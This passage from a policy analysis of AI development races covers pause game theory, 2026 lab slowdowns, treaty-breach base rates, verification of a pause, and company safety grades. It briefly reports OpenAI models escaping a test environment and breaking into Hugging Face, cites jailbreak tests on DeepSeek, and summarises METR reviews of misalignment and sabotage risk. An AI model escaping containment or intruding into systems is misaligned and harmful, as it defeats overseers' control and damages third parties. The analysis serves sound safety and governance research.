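| Gan | A fixed commitment to do less research | No | Slows slightly if the restraint is large |

A leader's stop can persuade a rival to stop only if the rival can see it. An irreversible stop is more persuasive than a pause that may end in six weeks, because it gives the rival much more assurance that it won't fall behind if it stops too. However, a firm that can resume can also threaten to race again if the other cheats, and this threat can hold both back.

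All four models assume that a disaster ruins every firm, so that assumption alone can't explain why their results differ. The share of the danger that a rival controls matters more. When there are two firms and only the most advanced system is dangerous, the last firm still developing controls all the remaining danger. In Gan's model, each of three companies adds its own share of the danger, so a rival that slows down removes only part of it while giving up some of its own chance at the prize.

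Gan's assumption seems closer to the current AI industry, where several American firms are within a few months of each other. But the companies in Gan's model fix their research shares for the whole period, so they can't punish a rival for speeding up or reward it for slowing down. Real companies can do both, which makes somewhat more restraint possible than the 35 percent figure suggests.

### A race in the laboratory

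Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 338 participants online and paired them as competing technology companies. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff whatever the other player did. After the fifth round, each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize but might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. This risk rose with how often the player had chosen Unsafe, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the treatment.

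Before the experiment, the researchers registered a prediction that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but they found no difference. Participants' general willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices either. The researchers added the 10 percent treatment later.

The finding in the paper's title comes from exploratory analysis done after both predictions had failed. The clearest pattern was imitation. When two players were level and one had just played Safe, that player's odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. The effect of falling behind was weaker. If both had just played Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered that player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result is barely significant when the analysis includes players' first-round choices (p =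 0.048) and not significant when it leaves them out (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, being ahead was associated with slightly more Unsafe play, if anything.

So the experiment gives some reason to expect that one company's restraint will encourage another's, but little reason to think that a company's position in the race determines how reckless it is. The analogy is also distant, because players could choose a safer method but could not stop, and a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. If a disaster had hurt both players, each would have benefited more from the other's restraint and had more to gain by free-riding on it.

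### The delays of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its model training (quoted in Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). The pause lasted two weeks, according to Fortune (2026). Gonzales (2026), in *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold*, described it more narrowly, as a pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on the latest models OpenAI intended to deploy.

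A second slowdown concerned Astra, an unreleased model that played no part in the break-in. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of the company's safety framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

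Anthropic did not at first follow OpenAI in pausing training. On August 14 it said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. OpenAI disclosed its pause four days later. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* described the two companies as publicly diverging just as both were preparing to go public.

By September 2 Anthropic's tone had changed. Fortune (2026) reported on "temporary pace changes" and a post in which Anthropic promised to explain within weeks how it would contribute to coordination on pacing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that the changes were a good first step but that the industry needed predictable, verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions. After Amodei's essay later that month, Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk expressed support for slowing down.

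OpenAI's slowdown was already ending less than four weeks after the company announced it. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was "critical" and announced that it would release the model soon, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI planned to give only a group of testers access to the most advanced cyber capabilities at first.

It is hard to tell whether OpenAI's restraint influenced Anthropic. Every major AI company had reported security incidents that summer, and employees of several had signed the letter on pacing, so both companies may have been reacting to the same events. Staff pressure may have mattered as much as competition. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if the company had not paused. At most, the episode shows that a close rival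 can refuse to stop and then move toward restraint a few weeks later.

On November 30, Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. By early December, it was too soon to judge whether rivals would respond. Even if they matched the delay, the effect might be small. The AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or at most about half a day per week of delay. Smaller-scale research continues in the meantime, and much of what researchers learn from it can go into the postponed model.

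To estimate the rival rate, an analyst should ask how much later a rival would reach the dangerous capability, not how long its announced pause is. A rival that matches a six-week training delay but keeps its researchers working may reach that capability only days later than it otherwise would have.

### What the companies have promised

A company's public commitments are some evidence of what it will do next. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, when Anthropic floated a global mechanism for slowing AI, it wanted the leading companies to take part and a credible way to show that they had slowed. Similarly, the firms in *Racing to Ruin* want to stop together, but none wants to stop first.

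The companies' safety frameworks also contain clauses about competitors. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company relax its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework.

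The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar exception. The company might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's contribution to the risk would then be small. The February 2026 version committed the company to delay development if its leaders thought that Anthropic was ahead of other developers and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

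The exceptions for reckless competitors allow a company to become less careful when a rival is careless, so one reckless developer could lower standards at several companies. They don't commit a company to stop when a rival stops. The condition about being ahead is weak too, because leading American firms are often only weeks apart and know little about each other's unreleased models. Each could reasonably doubt that its lead is big enough to allow a delay.

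A fixed capability threshold is a better guide to when a company will slow down. OpenAI slowed work on Astra because of its own test results, without waiting for a rival to slow down. A follower with a similar rule would keep going when the leader stopped, and slow down only when its own system reached the same level. The follower in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* behaves similarly. If the rule makes the follower hold back before a crossing would occur, the leader may lose its lead but still prevent an early crossing.

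### Putting the response into the equation

The equation now uses three numbers for each rival instead of one: the probability f that the rival follows, its rate of crossing if it does (μ_F), and its rate if it doesn't (μ_N). A rival should count as following only if it stops working toward the crossing, whatever it announces. If it only slows down slightly, the slowdown should be included in μ_N. In Gan's model, for instance, the rivals' cutback delays their arrival from month 18 to month 20, which would reduce μ_N by only about a tenth.

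At the start of the wait, the expected rival rate is

f × μ_F + (1 − f) × μ_N.

Suppose that μ_F is 0.05 a year, μ_N is 0.5 a year and f is 30 percent. The average is then 0.365 a year, which is above the 0.19 at which the best wait in the running example falls to zero. A party that relied on this average would wait only if f were above about 68 percent, so here it would not wait at all.

But the average is the wrong number to use if the party can watch what the rival does. It could pause for three months, then keep waiting if the rival follows and cross if it doesn't. If the rival follows, the best wait is 6.4 years, and the chance of a good outcome is 3.65 percentage points higher than if the party crosses at once. If the rival doesn't follow, the three lost months lower that chance by 0.76 points. The pause is worthwhile if f × 3.65 exceeds (1 − f) × 0.76, which means that f, the chance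 that the rival follows, has to be above about 17 percent.

| Time needed to see whether the rival follows | Chance of following needed to justify a pause |
|---|---|
| One month | 7% |
| Three months | 17% |
| One year | 44% |
| The party must fix its crossing date in advance | 68% |

These thresholds assume that the cautious party could cross immediately and can tell for certain at the end of the trial period whether the rival has also stopped. They would be higher if the rival could pretend to stop. Still, a short trial pause can make sense even when the rival will probably keep going, as long as the cautious party can soon see whether it has.

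The 2026 record is too limited to estimate f from observed frequencies. For a close American competitor asked to stop completely within three months, a range of 10 to 30 percent seems reasonable. Anthropic's initial refusal in August and the weak response in Gan's model support the low end, while the executives' stated support for slowing down and the pressure from their employees support the high end. This range is a judgment, and it shouldn't be applied to a foreign company or a government program, because both sides in the August episode were American firms under the same government.

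If several rivals are close behind the leader, a long pause requires all of them to follow. Suppose an American company pauses when two domestic rivals are a month or two behind it and the best Chinese developer would need about a year to catch up. The pause can last most of that year if both domestic rivals stop, but it may end within two months if either continues. If each follows with a probability of 30 percent and they decide independently, the chance that both stop is 9 percent. If the second always copies the first, the chance is 30 percent. A leader deciding whether to stop first should therefore estimate both how likely each rival is to follow and whether one rival's stop would lead the others to stop.

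## Estimating the chance that an agreement to wait is broken

When the leader and its rivals have agreed to wait, the main danger is *defection*, in which a party withdraws openly or keeps working in secret. A defector still has to reach the dangerous capability, and the other parties may find out in time to respond. The rival rate therefore depends on how often parties defect and how often they go undetected for long enough to succeed. No governments have agreed to pause AI development, so the evidence on both comes from other technologies.

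### What happened to earlier agreements

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It took effect in March 1975 without any inspections. The Soviet Union, which administered the treaty with the United States and Britain, was already expanding a secret weapons program behind a civilian organization called Biopreparat. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but the Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and outside experts disagreed for years about which explanation was true.

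The first detailed account of the Soviet Union's violation of the Biological Weapons Convention came from Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat director who defected to Britain in 1989, more than 14 years after the convention took effect. Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992. By then the program had employed tens of thousands of people and, according to defectors, had produced tons of smallpox and anthrax. An AI agreement would probably include some inspections, and large data centers are harder to disguise than fermenters. But a secret AI project might need only about a year to catch up with a leading developer that had halted, so detection would have to be much faster than it was in the Soviet case.

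Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects their declared nuclear material. The agency's board has found six countries in breach of their inspection agreements. The dates in the table are approximate because it is hard to determine when a secret program began.

| Country | Secret work began | Exposed | Delay | What the breach achieved |
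|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1981 | 1991 | 10 years | Enrichment plants, no bomb |
| Romania | 1985 | 1992 | 7 years | A tiny amount of plutonium |
| North Korea | 1989 | 1992 | 3 years | Plutonium, and a bomb test in 2006 |
| Libya | 1995 | 2003 | 8 years | Centrifuge parts, no bomb |
| Iran | 1985 | 2002 | 17 years | Enrichment technology, no bomb |
| Syria | 2001 | 2007 | 6 years | A reactor, which Israel destroyed |

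Inspectors caught North Korea because their samples contradicted its declaration. They did much worse where a country had declared nothing. Iraq's program came to light after the country lost a war, Iranian exiles publicized the enrichment site at Natanz, and Romania's new government reported the old government's violations. North Korea is the only one of the six that built a nuclear weapon, and it left the treaty before testing one. The six were mostly weak states trying to acquire a technology that others had mastered decades earlier, whereas the countries most likely to break an AI pause are those closest to the frontier.

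Scientists have kept at least one agreement without any government to enforce it. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared the experiments might give bacteria new toxins, resistance to antibiotics or genes from tumor viruses. No researcher is known to have broken the pause, which lasted until February 1975, when scientists at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules for most of the work.

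The rules that followed the 1974 pause were not kept as well. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the insulin gene, used a ring of bacterial DNA that the National Institutes of Health had not yet approved. *Science* reported the breach the same year. By then the team had destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved version, so it gained little. The 1974 pause was easier to keep because it lasted seven months, few laboratories could do the experiments, and nobody stood to gain much power by going ahead.

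The fourth case is the birth of children from edited embryos. In December 2015 the organizers of an international summit declared it irresponsible to use edited embryos to start a pregnancy before the safety problems had been solved and society broadly agreed to it. The statement was not binding, although Chinese guidelines already prohibited the practice. He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, started recruiting couples in 2017, and twins from embryos he had edited were born in 2018. *MIT Technology Review* exposed the project in November of that year, about 20 months after recruitment began and shortly after the births. Several American scientists had known of He's plans but not made them public.

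A Chinese court later sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison. The edits didn't reproduce the protective mutation he wanted, and no one else has announced a similar birth. One small team could do all of this work with ordinary laboratory equipment. A small team can't yet develop frontier AI with ordinary equipment, but it would come closer to being able to if someone stole a leading model.

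Arms control between the superpowers is a closer match. The 1972 treaty on missile defense restricted where each side could build large radars. American satellites spotted an illegal one near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, before it was working, and the Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to tear the radar down. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of having tested a cruise missile banned by the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and it withdrew from that treaty in 2019. A cruise missile is much easier to hide than a radar, just as secret work on algorithms would be easier to hide than a secret data center.

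### From a few breaches to a yearly rate

With n breaches in N years of exposure, a common estimate of the yearly rate is

(n + 0.5) / N.

Dividing n by N would give a rate of zero for any agreement that nobody has broken yet, however short its history. The extra half comes from using the Jeffreys prior, a standard Bayesian prior for an unknown rate, which is proportional to one over the square root of the rate. The average of the updated distribution is then (n + 0.5) / N.

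The choice of N often matters more than the formula. Suppose we count the Soviet program as the only clear breach of the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention has had roughly 130 members on average over 50 years, so N is 6,500 state-years and the estimate is 1.5 / 6,500, or 0.023 percent a year for each member. But most members could not have run a large biological weapons program. If only about ten could, N is 500 state-years and the rate is 0.3 percent, 13 times higher. For a five-year pause between two countries, the chance that at least one starts cheating is 0.2 percent by the first estimate and 3 percent by the second.

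Even when N is settled, a single breach is too little data to estimate the rate precisely. The 90 percent interval runs from about 0.18 / N to 3.9 / N, which for the ten capable states is 0.04 to 0.8 percent a year.

Estimates are also biased low because some breaches may still be secret. If a breach takes 14 years to surface, the last 14 years of apparent compliance are weak evidence. Leaving out those years cuts the capable states' exposure from 500 to 360 state-years and raises the rate to 0.4 percent.

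More seriously, a yearly rate poorly describes the Soviet Union's violation, because it was already cheating on the day the convention took effect rather than starting some years later. It may be better to estimate how likely a party is to sign in bad faith, as one of the three governments that administered the convention did. The corresponding estimate for a proportion is (n + 0.5) / (N + 1), where N is now the number of parties, which gives 1.5 / 4, or about 38 percent. Three governments are a tiny sample, and choosing the three most powerful members after the fact raises the estimate. Still, an agreement on AI would depend mainly on parties like these, not on the convention's average member.

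The recombinant DNA pause shows the opposite difficulty. It had zero breaches in seven months, but the rate estimated from that record depends on the unit chosen. If the unit is the pause as a whole, the estimate is 0.86 breaches a year, which comes almost entirely from the prior. If about 100 laboratories could have done the experiments and each counts as a unit, the estimate is 0.86 percent per laboratory per year.

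Nuclear weapons provide more events. The six breaches in the table, over about 8,000 state-years, give 0.08 percent a year per member. For the treaty as a whole, the rate is 6.5 / 55, or about 12 percent a year, so some member starts cheating roughly every eight or nine years. Restricting the denominator to the 40 or so countries with a strong nuclear industry would mean restricting the breaches in the same way, which would exclude Libya and Syria because they relied on foreign suppliers.

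Philipp Bleek, a political scientist who compiled a history of national nuclear decisions, counts 31 countries that at least explored building nuclear weapons, of which 17 started programs and 10 acquired weapons. Over roughly 10,000 country-years from 1945 to 2017, those counts work out to a little under 0.2 percent a year for starting a program and 0.1 percent a year for acquiring weapons. These rates cover all countries, whether or not they had promised to abstain.

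Statistical studies estimate how such rates vary with a country's circumstances. Sonali Singh and Christopher Way applied hazard models to the years from 1945 to 2000 and found that countries were more likely to seek nuclear weapons if they had dangerous rivals and less likely if a great power protected them. Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke found that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to start weapons programs, though they found no such effect on proliferation worldwide. Part of the difference between members and others must come from who signs, since a government that doesn't want the bomb gives up little by promising not to build it. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this and still found that the treaty helped limit proliferation.

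The United States and China are each other's most dangerous rival, have the technical means, and have no protector to rely on. These studies suggest that both would be much more likely to defect than an average country, so the rate of 0.08 percent is too low for an AI agreement between them.

### When cheating pays

Historical rates can't show how much a given inspection system would help. Gan instead asks what would make two governments prefer to comply with an agreement to pause research on new capabilities while continuing their safety work. At each review date, each government can keep to the pause or secretly advance.

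A government's payoff depends on whether there is a catastrophe, who controls the technology and what development costs. In the example, survival is worth 1 and sole control is worth another 4, which the two governments split equally if both pause or both develop the technology. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one develops it and 40 percent if both do. Developing it reduces a government's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2.

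If both governments pause, each gets 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5. If one advances alone and isn't caught, it gets 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. If both race, each gets 1.0. Without monitoring, each government therefore does better by advancing, whatever the other does, and both end up with 1.0 instead of 2.5.

Monitoring changes this if it catches a cheater early enough for the other side to restart. A cheater who is caught in time falls back to the racing payoff of 1.0. If P is the chance of being caught in time, complying is at least as good as cheating when

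2.5 ≥ P × 1.0 + (1 − P) × 3.2,

which requires P to be at least 0.7 / 2.2, or about 32 percent. Deterrence doesn't need near-certain detection here because cheating adds only 0.7 to the payoff, while getting caught costs 1.5.

How soon cheating must be detected depends on how long the follower needs to catch up with the halted leader, which is 12 months at the start of the pause. If evidence of cheating turns up at a constant rate, a 32 percent chance of finding it within 12 months requires one finding every 31 months on average. Monitoring at that level costs each government 0.86, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating.

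As computing power grows, the catch-up time shrinks, so monitors have less and less time to achieve the same 32 percent chance of detection, and monitoring becomes more expensive.

| Month of the pause | Time to catch a cheater | Average time to a finding needed for deterrence | Payoff from cooperating, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 31 months | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22 | 1.30 |
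| 18 | 7.1 | 19 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15 | 0.70 |

When inspectors have less than 6.9 months to catch a cheater, adequate monitoring costs more than the 1.5 that cooperation is worth. In the example, this happens at month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but both governments would rather race than pay for the monitoring.

The date when support lapses is sensitive to almost every assumption. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8, while doubling the cost prevents any agreement from starting. If a government needs two months to restart after it learns of a breach, support lapses at month 10.9. Rivals that are more alike also have less time. With equal computing power, the follower needs only 4.4 months to catch up even at the start, so the two could never agree at the original monitoring cost.

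Gan also finds that the pause would last longer if the agreement committed the follower to do as much safety research as the leader. Cooperation would then be safer and hence more valuable, and support would last until month 25.5. Another remedy is to freeze both countries' chip stocks, which would stop growth in those stocks from shortening the catch-up time, as long as neither country had a hidden stock.

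Gan acknowledges that no evidence supports the values of survival and control, so month 18.9 is not a forecast for any real treaty. The example's risks are also much lower than those in the AI development scenario that supplies the catch-up times. In that scenario a race carries an 80 percent risk, so a government that discovered cheating would at first rather stay paused than join the race. Its threat to restart would not be credible, and no amount of monitoring would deter the cheater. After about six months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough to make the threat credible. Cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

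In the game, a cheater also succeeds by passing the halted leader, even if the leader later finishes first. Suppose the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out a 36-month pause without noticing. The follower gets ahead, but the leader still reaches the final stage of AI development first, in month 39.6, because its research is much faster. Cheating is therefore dangerous in this scenario only if the follower can use its temporary lead, perhaps to attack the other country or sabotage its data centers.

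Most importantly for estimating the rival rate, deterring a calculating government is much easier than stopping one that cheats anyway. At the minimum level of monitoring, 68 percent of secret programs would succeed. Cutting that to 10 percent at the start of the pause would require six times as much monitoring and impose a loss of about 5.2 on each side, more than three times what cooperation is worth to them.

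### Finding a hidden project

The nuclear record gives a rough idea of how much detection would have to improve. The average delay for the six breaches was 8.5 years. If evidence of a secret AI project turned up at that rate, the chance of finding it within 12 months would be about 11 percent, compared with the 32 percent that Gan's example requires. The true average may be longer, because the table can't include programs that nobody has found. But intelligence agencies sometimes knew of a program before the public did, and an AI treaty could allow much more intrusive inspections.

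In May 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors a global halt, still treated monitoring as an open research problem. Its agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), includes the questions of which computing power governments would need to monitor during a halt and how to tell whether known data centers were violating it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) addresses the monitoring of research into better algorithms, which chip controls don't cover.

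Scher, who works at the same institute, lists 28 mechanisms. Eight are for finding covert projects, 12 for supervising organizations that have declared themselves, five for checking how declared chips are used and three for keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading. Five of the 28, such as having leaders announce that they take compliance seriously, don't verify anything in the usual sense. Some of the others aren't ready to use.

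Scher ranks whistleblowers first among ways to detect covert projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission offers informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could also offer asylum to a whistleblower's family. History supports Scher's ranking, since Pasechnik revealed more about Biopreparat than satellites had. But no one like him came forward for 14 years, and the scientists who knew about He Jiankui's embryos kept quiet.

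International inspectors could also search suspicious sites at short notice. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can already demand such inspections, and the accused country can't refuse, but no member has ever demanded one. An inspection power that goes unused should add little to the estimated detection rate.

Declared companies are easier to watch. The US nuclear regulator has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher suggests doing the same at AI companies. Automated reviewers could check all of a company's code and protect its secrets by reporting only possible violations. Somebody would have to make sure the reviewing AI was competent and hadn't been tricked. Inspectors could also test a company's models for improvements that its declared research can't explain.

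Small-scale research is the hardest to find. Scher cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models of 2024, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of them with less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most valuable innovations only produce a clear benefit at large scale. A secret project that wanted to build a frontier system would eventually need far more chips, which would make it easier to find.

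The supply of researchers is a second limit on a secret project. Scher puts the number of researchers who matter at the frontier in the tens of thousands, few enough to monitor in principle. Making the research illegal might reduce the effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level, though Scher calls this speculative. This limit would disappear if AI systems took over most of the research, because a government could copy them and run them in secret.

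None of this gives a detection rate that an analyst could use in Gan's game. The catalogue ranks its mechanisms informally by cost and benefit, and most of them have never been tried on AI research.

The AI Futures Project's AI 2040 plan, also called Plan A, combines several of these methods. In Gan's summary, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Both countries declare how much computing power they have. Inspectors count chips and audit data centers, training takes place only in audited clusters, and each country opens its research to the other.

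The plan's pause lasts five years, more than three times as long as governments support a pause in Gan's main example. A pause that long would need cheaper monitoring, a limit on chips or a larger gain from cooperation. The six years between the agreement and the pause could help by giving inspectors time to find out what works. Open research makes secret advances easier to recognize, but it could also help the follower catch up faster if it later defected.

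### What the White House Accord requires

The main agreement among American AI companies in 2026, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, doesn't require anyone to wait. President Trump, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president signed it on September 29. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* calls the agreement the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

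Trump published the two-page text on Truth Social the same day, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. It asks companies that train and deploy frontier models for four layers of oversight, which Mascellino (2026) sets out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
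- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The steps are voluntary for now, but *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes a passage that leaves room for turning them into law later. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and spoke of a committee of about ten people to oversee it.

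Gan points out that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on the speed of development, so a signatory could develop as fast as it liked without breaking it. In Gan's model of three competing companies, the accord doesn't slow anyone down, because each company gains as much as before from getting ahead. The accord's audits could make development safer at the same speed, but even if every company had to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, the risk would fall only from 75 to 54 percent. If the companies also chose a common speed, the risk would be 4 percent.

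An analyst shouldn't lower the rival rate because the companies signed the accord, or treat their compliance with it as evidence that they would honor a pause. The accord might still make a later pause easier to verify, since outside auditors would already know the companies' systems. But no Chinese company signed it, so it wouldn't help verify a pause between the two countries.

### A one-time risk or a yearly one

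The decision to wait depends heavily on whether cheating is a risk only at the start or one that recurs every year. Suppose there is a 38 percent chance that a rival signs in bad faith, and a 68 percent chance that its secret program escapes detection for long enough. The chance of a secret crossing is then about 26 percent.

If the danger of a secret crossing were 26 percent in every year, the rival rate would be 0.3 a year. That is above the 0.19 at which the best wait in the running example falls to zero, so the cautious party should cross immediately, for an 80 percent chance of a good outcome. Suppose instead that 26 percent is the chance that the rival is dishonest, and that a dishonest rival crosses after about a year while an honest one never does. Waiting the full 30 years then gives a 70 percent chance of a good outcome if the rival is dishonest, which is the rival's own chance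 of success, and 96 percent if it is honest. The average is 89 percent, which is better than the 80 percent from crossing immediately, so the pause is worthwhile despite the risk that the rival breaks it.

The cautious party could also use the first year and cross just before a cheater would, which gives an 82 percent chance of a good outcome. Waiting longer is better unless the chance of a secret crossing is above about 55 percent.

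If the United States and China agreed to pause for several years, with inspections, a reasonable range for the chance that the other side would run a serious secret program is 10 to 40 percent. This judgment rests mostly on the superpowers' record with arms control. If two-thirds of such programs succeeded, the chance of a secret crossing would be roughly 7 to 27 percent, well below the 55 percent limit. But that limit applies only if the rival's own crossing carries a 30 percent risk of catastrophe. If the risk were 70 percent, the limit would drop to about 22 percent, and a chance of secret crossing near the top of the range would be too high to justify a long wait.

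## How much less safe would the rival be?

A rival that is about to build the technology adds to the cost of delay only if its attempt would be more dangerous than the cautious developer's. People who warn about reckless rivals usually say they take fewer precautions, but that matters only if the precautions change the chance of catastrophe. A separate worry is that the rival would do worse things with a technology that worked as intended. This affects the value of the rival's success, not the difference in safety.

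### Comparing precautions

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, publishes the broadest comparison of AI companies, the *AI Safety Index* (2026). For the July edition, its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities and protects whistleblowers. Seven outside experts then graded nine companies in six areas, and the institute averaged the grades on the American scale, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. The table shows each company's overall grade and its grades in three of the areas. "Existential safety" covers preparations for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and "current harms" includes models' scores on safety benchmarks.

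| Company | Overall | Safety framework | Existential safety | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D | C |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | F | D- |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | C- |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | D- |
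| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

Nationality is a poor predictor of these grades. America's xAI scored below two of the three Chinese companies, and France's Mistral came last. The Chinese companies did best on current harms, where Z.ai and Alibaba were just behind OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Chinese companies did much worse on risk assessment, where all three got an F and the leading American companies got a C+.

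Some of that difference may only reflect how much the companies publish. The Future of Life Institute relies mainly on public information and says it can't easily tell poor transparency from poor practice. Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer its survey. The institute also couldn't assess how much companies spend to protect their model weights from theft. The index doesn't cover Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3.

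The reviewers thought the Chinese companies' grades largely reflected China's regulations rather than the companies' own leadership on safety. That is a fair criticism of the companies, but a precaution works equally well whether a company chooses it or a government requires it.

The grades measure companies' policies, not the probability of catastrophe. Anthropic's score is three times Z.ai's, but its transition risk could be a third of Z.ai's or nearly the same. The existential safety grades are the most relevant to that risk, and the best companies got only a D+ on them.

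Companies' safety frameworks, in which they state what they will do if a model becomes dangerous, provide more specific evidence. The three Chinese companies and Mistral have not published one. xAI has, but its framework does not link crossing a danger threshold to a decision about release. The leaders' frameworks have gaps too. OpenAI's executives can overrule its safety advisory group, and it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. A framework shows that a company has planned for danger but is weaker evidence that it will stop. However, OpenAI did slow its work on Astra when its framework required it to.

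Tests of the models themselves depend less on what a company chooses to publish. Anthropic cites CAISI's test of DeepSeek's R1-0528, a 2025 model. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique (a way of getting around a model's refusals), R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. An independent assessment in 2026 found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 also refused far fewer requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons than the leading American models did.

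These results are good evidence that the Chinese models were easier to misuse, but little evidence of whether a developer would lose control of a much more capable system. Even for misuse, refusals may matter less than the decision to release the weights. Anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards, and after that a model that refused 92 percent of malicious requests is no safer than one that refused 6 percent.

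### Whether precautions change the odds

The most detailed evidence on how well precautions work comes from Anthropic, the company with the best grades. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the danger from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developers didn't intend. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment is unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent most of the harm. It calls prevention only "somewhat likely" for undetected misalignment that affects everything a model does.

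Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's outside assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than the safeguards or alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment, and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

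METR's earlier reviews also relied partly on facts that may not hold for stronger models. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) gave weight to limited capabilities, and its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) gave weight to several weeks of public use without a major incident. In November 2026, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already passed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

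If today's models are safe because their capabilities are limited, a careless rival's models are also safe as long as they are no more capable. The safety gap between such models is then small, whatever safety grades the companies receive. Limited capabilities no longer provide this protection once anyone builds a dangerously capable model, and a good record with weaker models doesn't show that the same precautions would work for that one.

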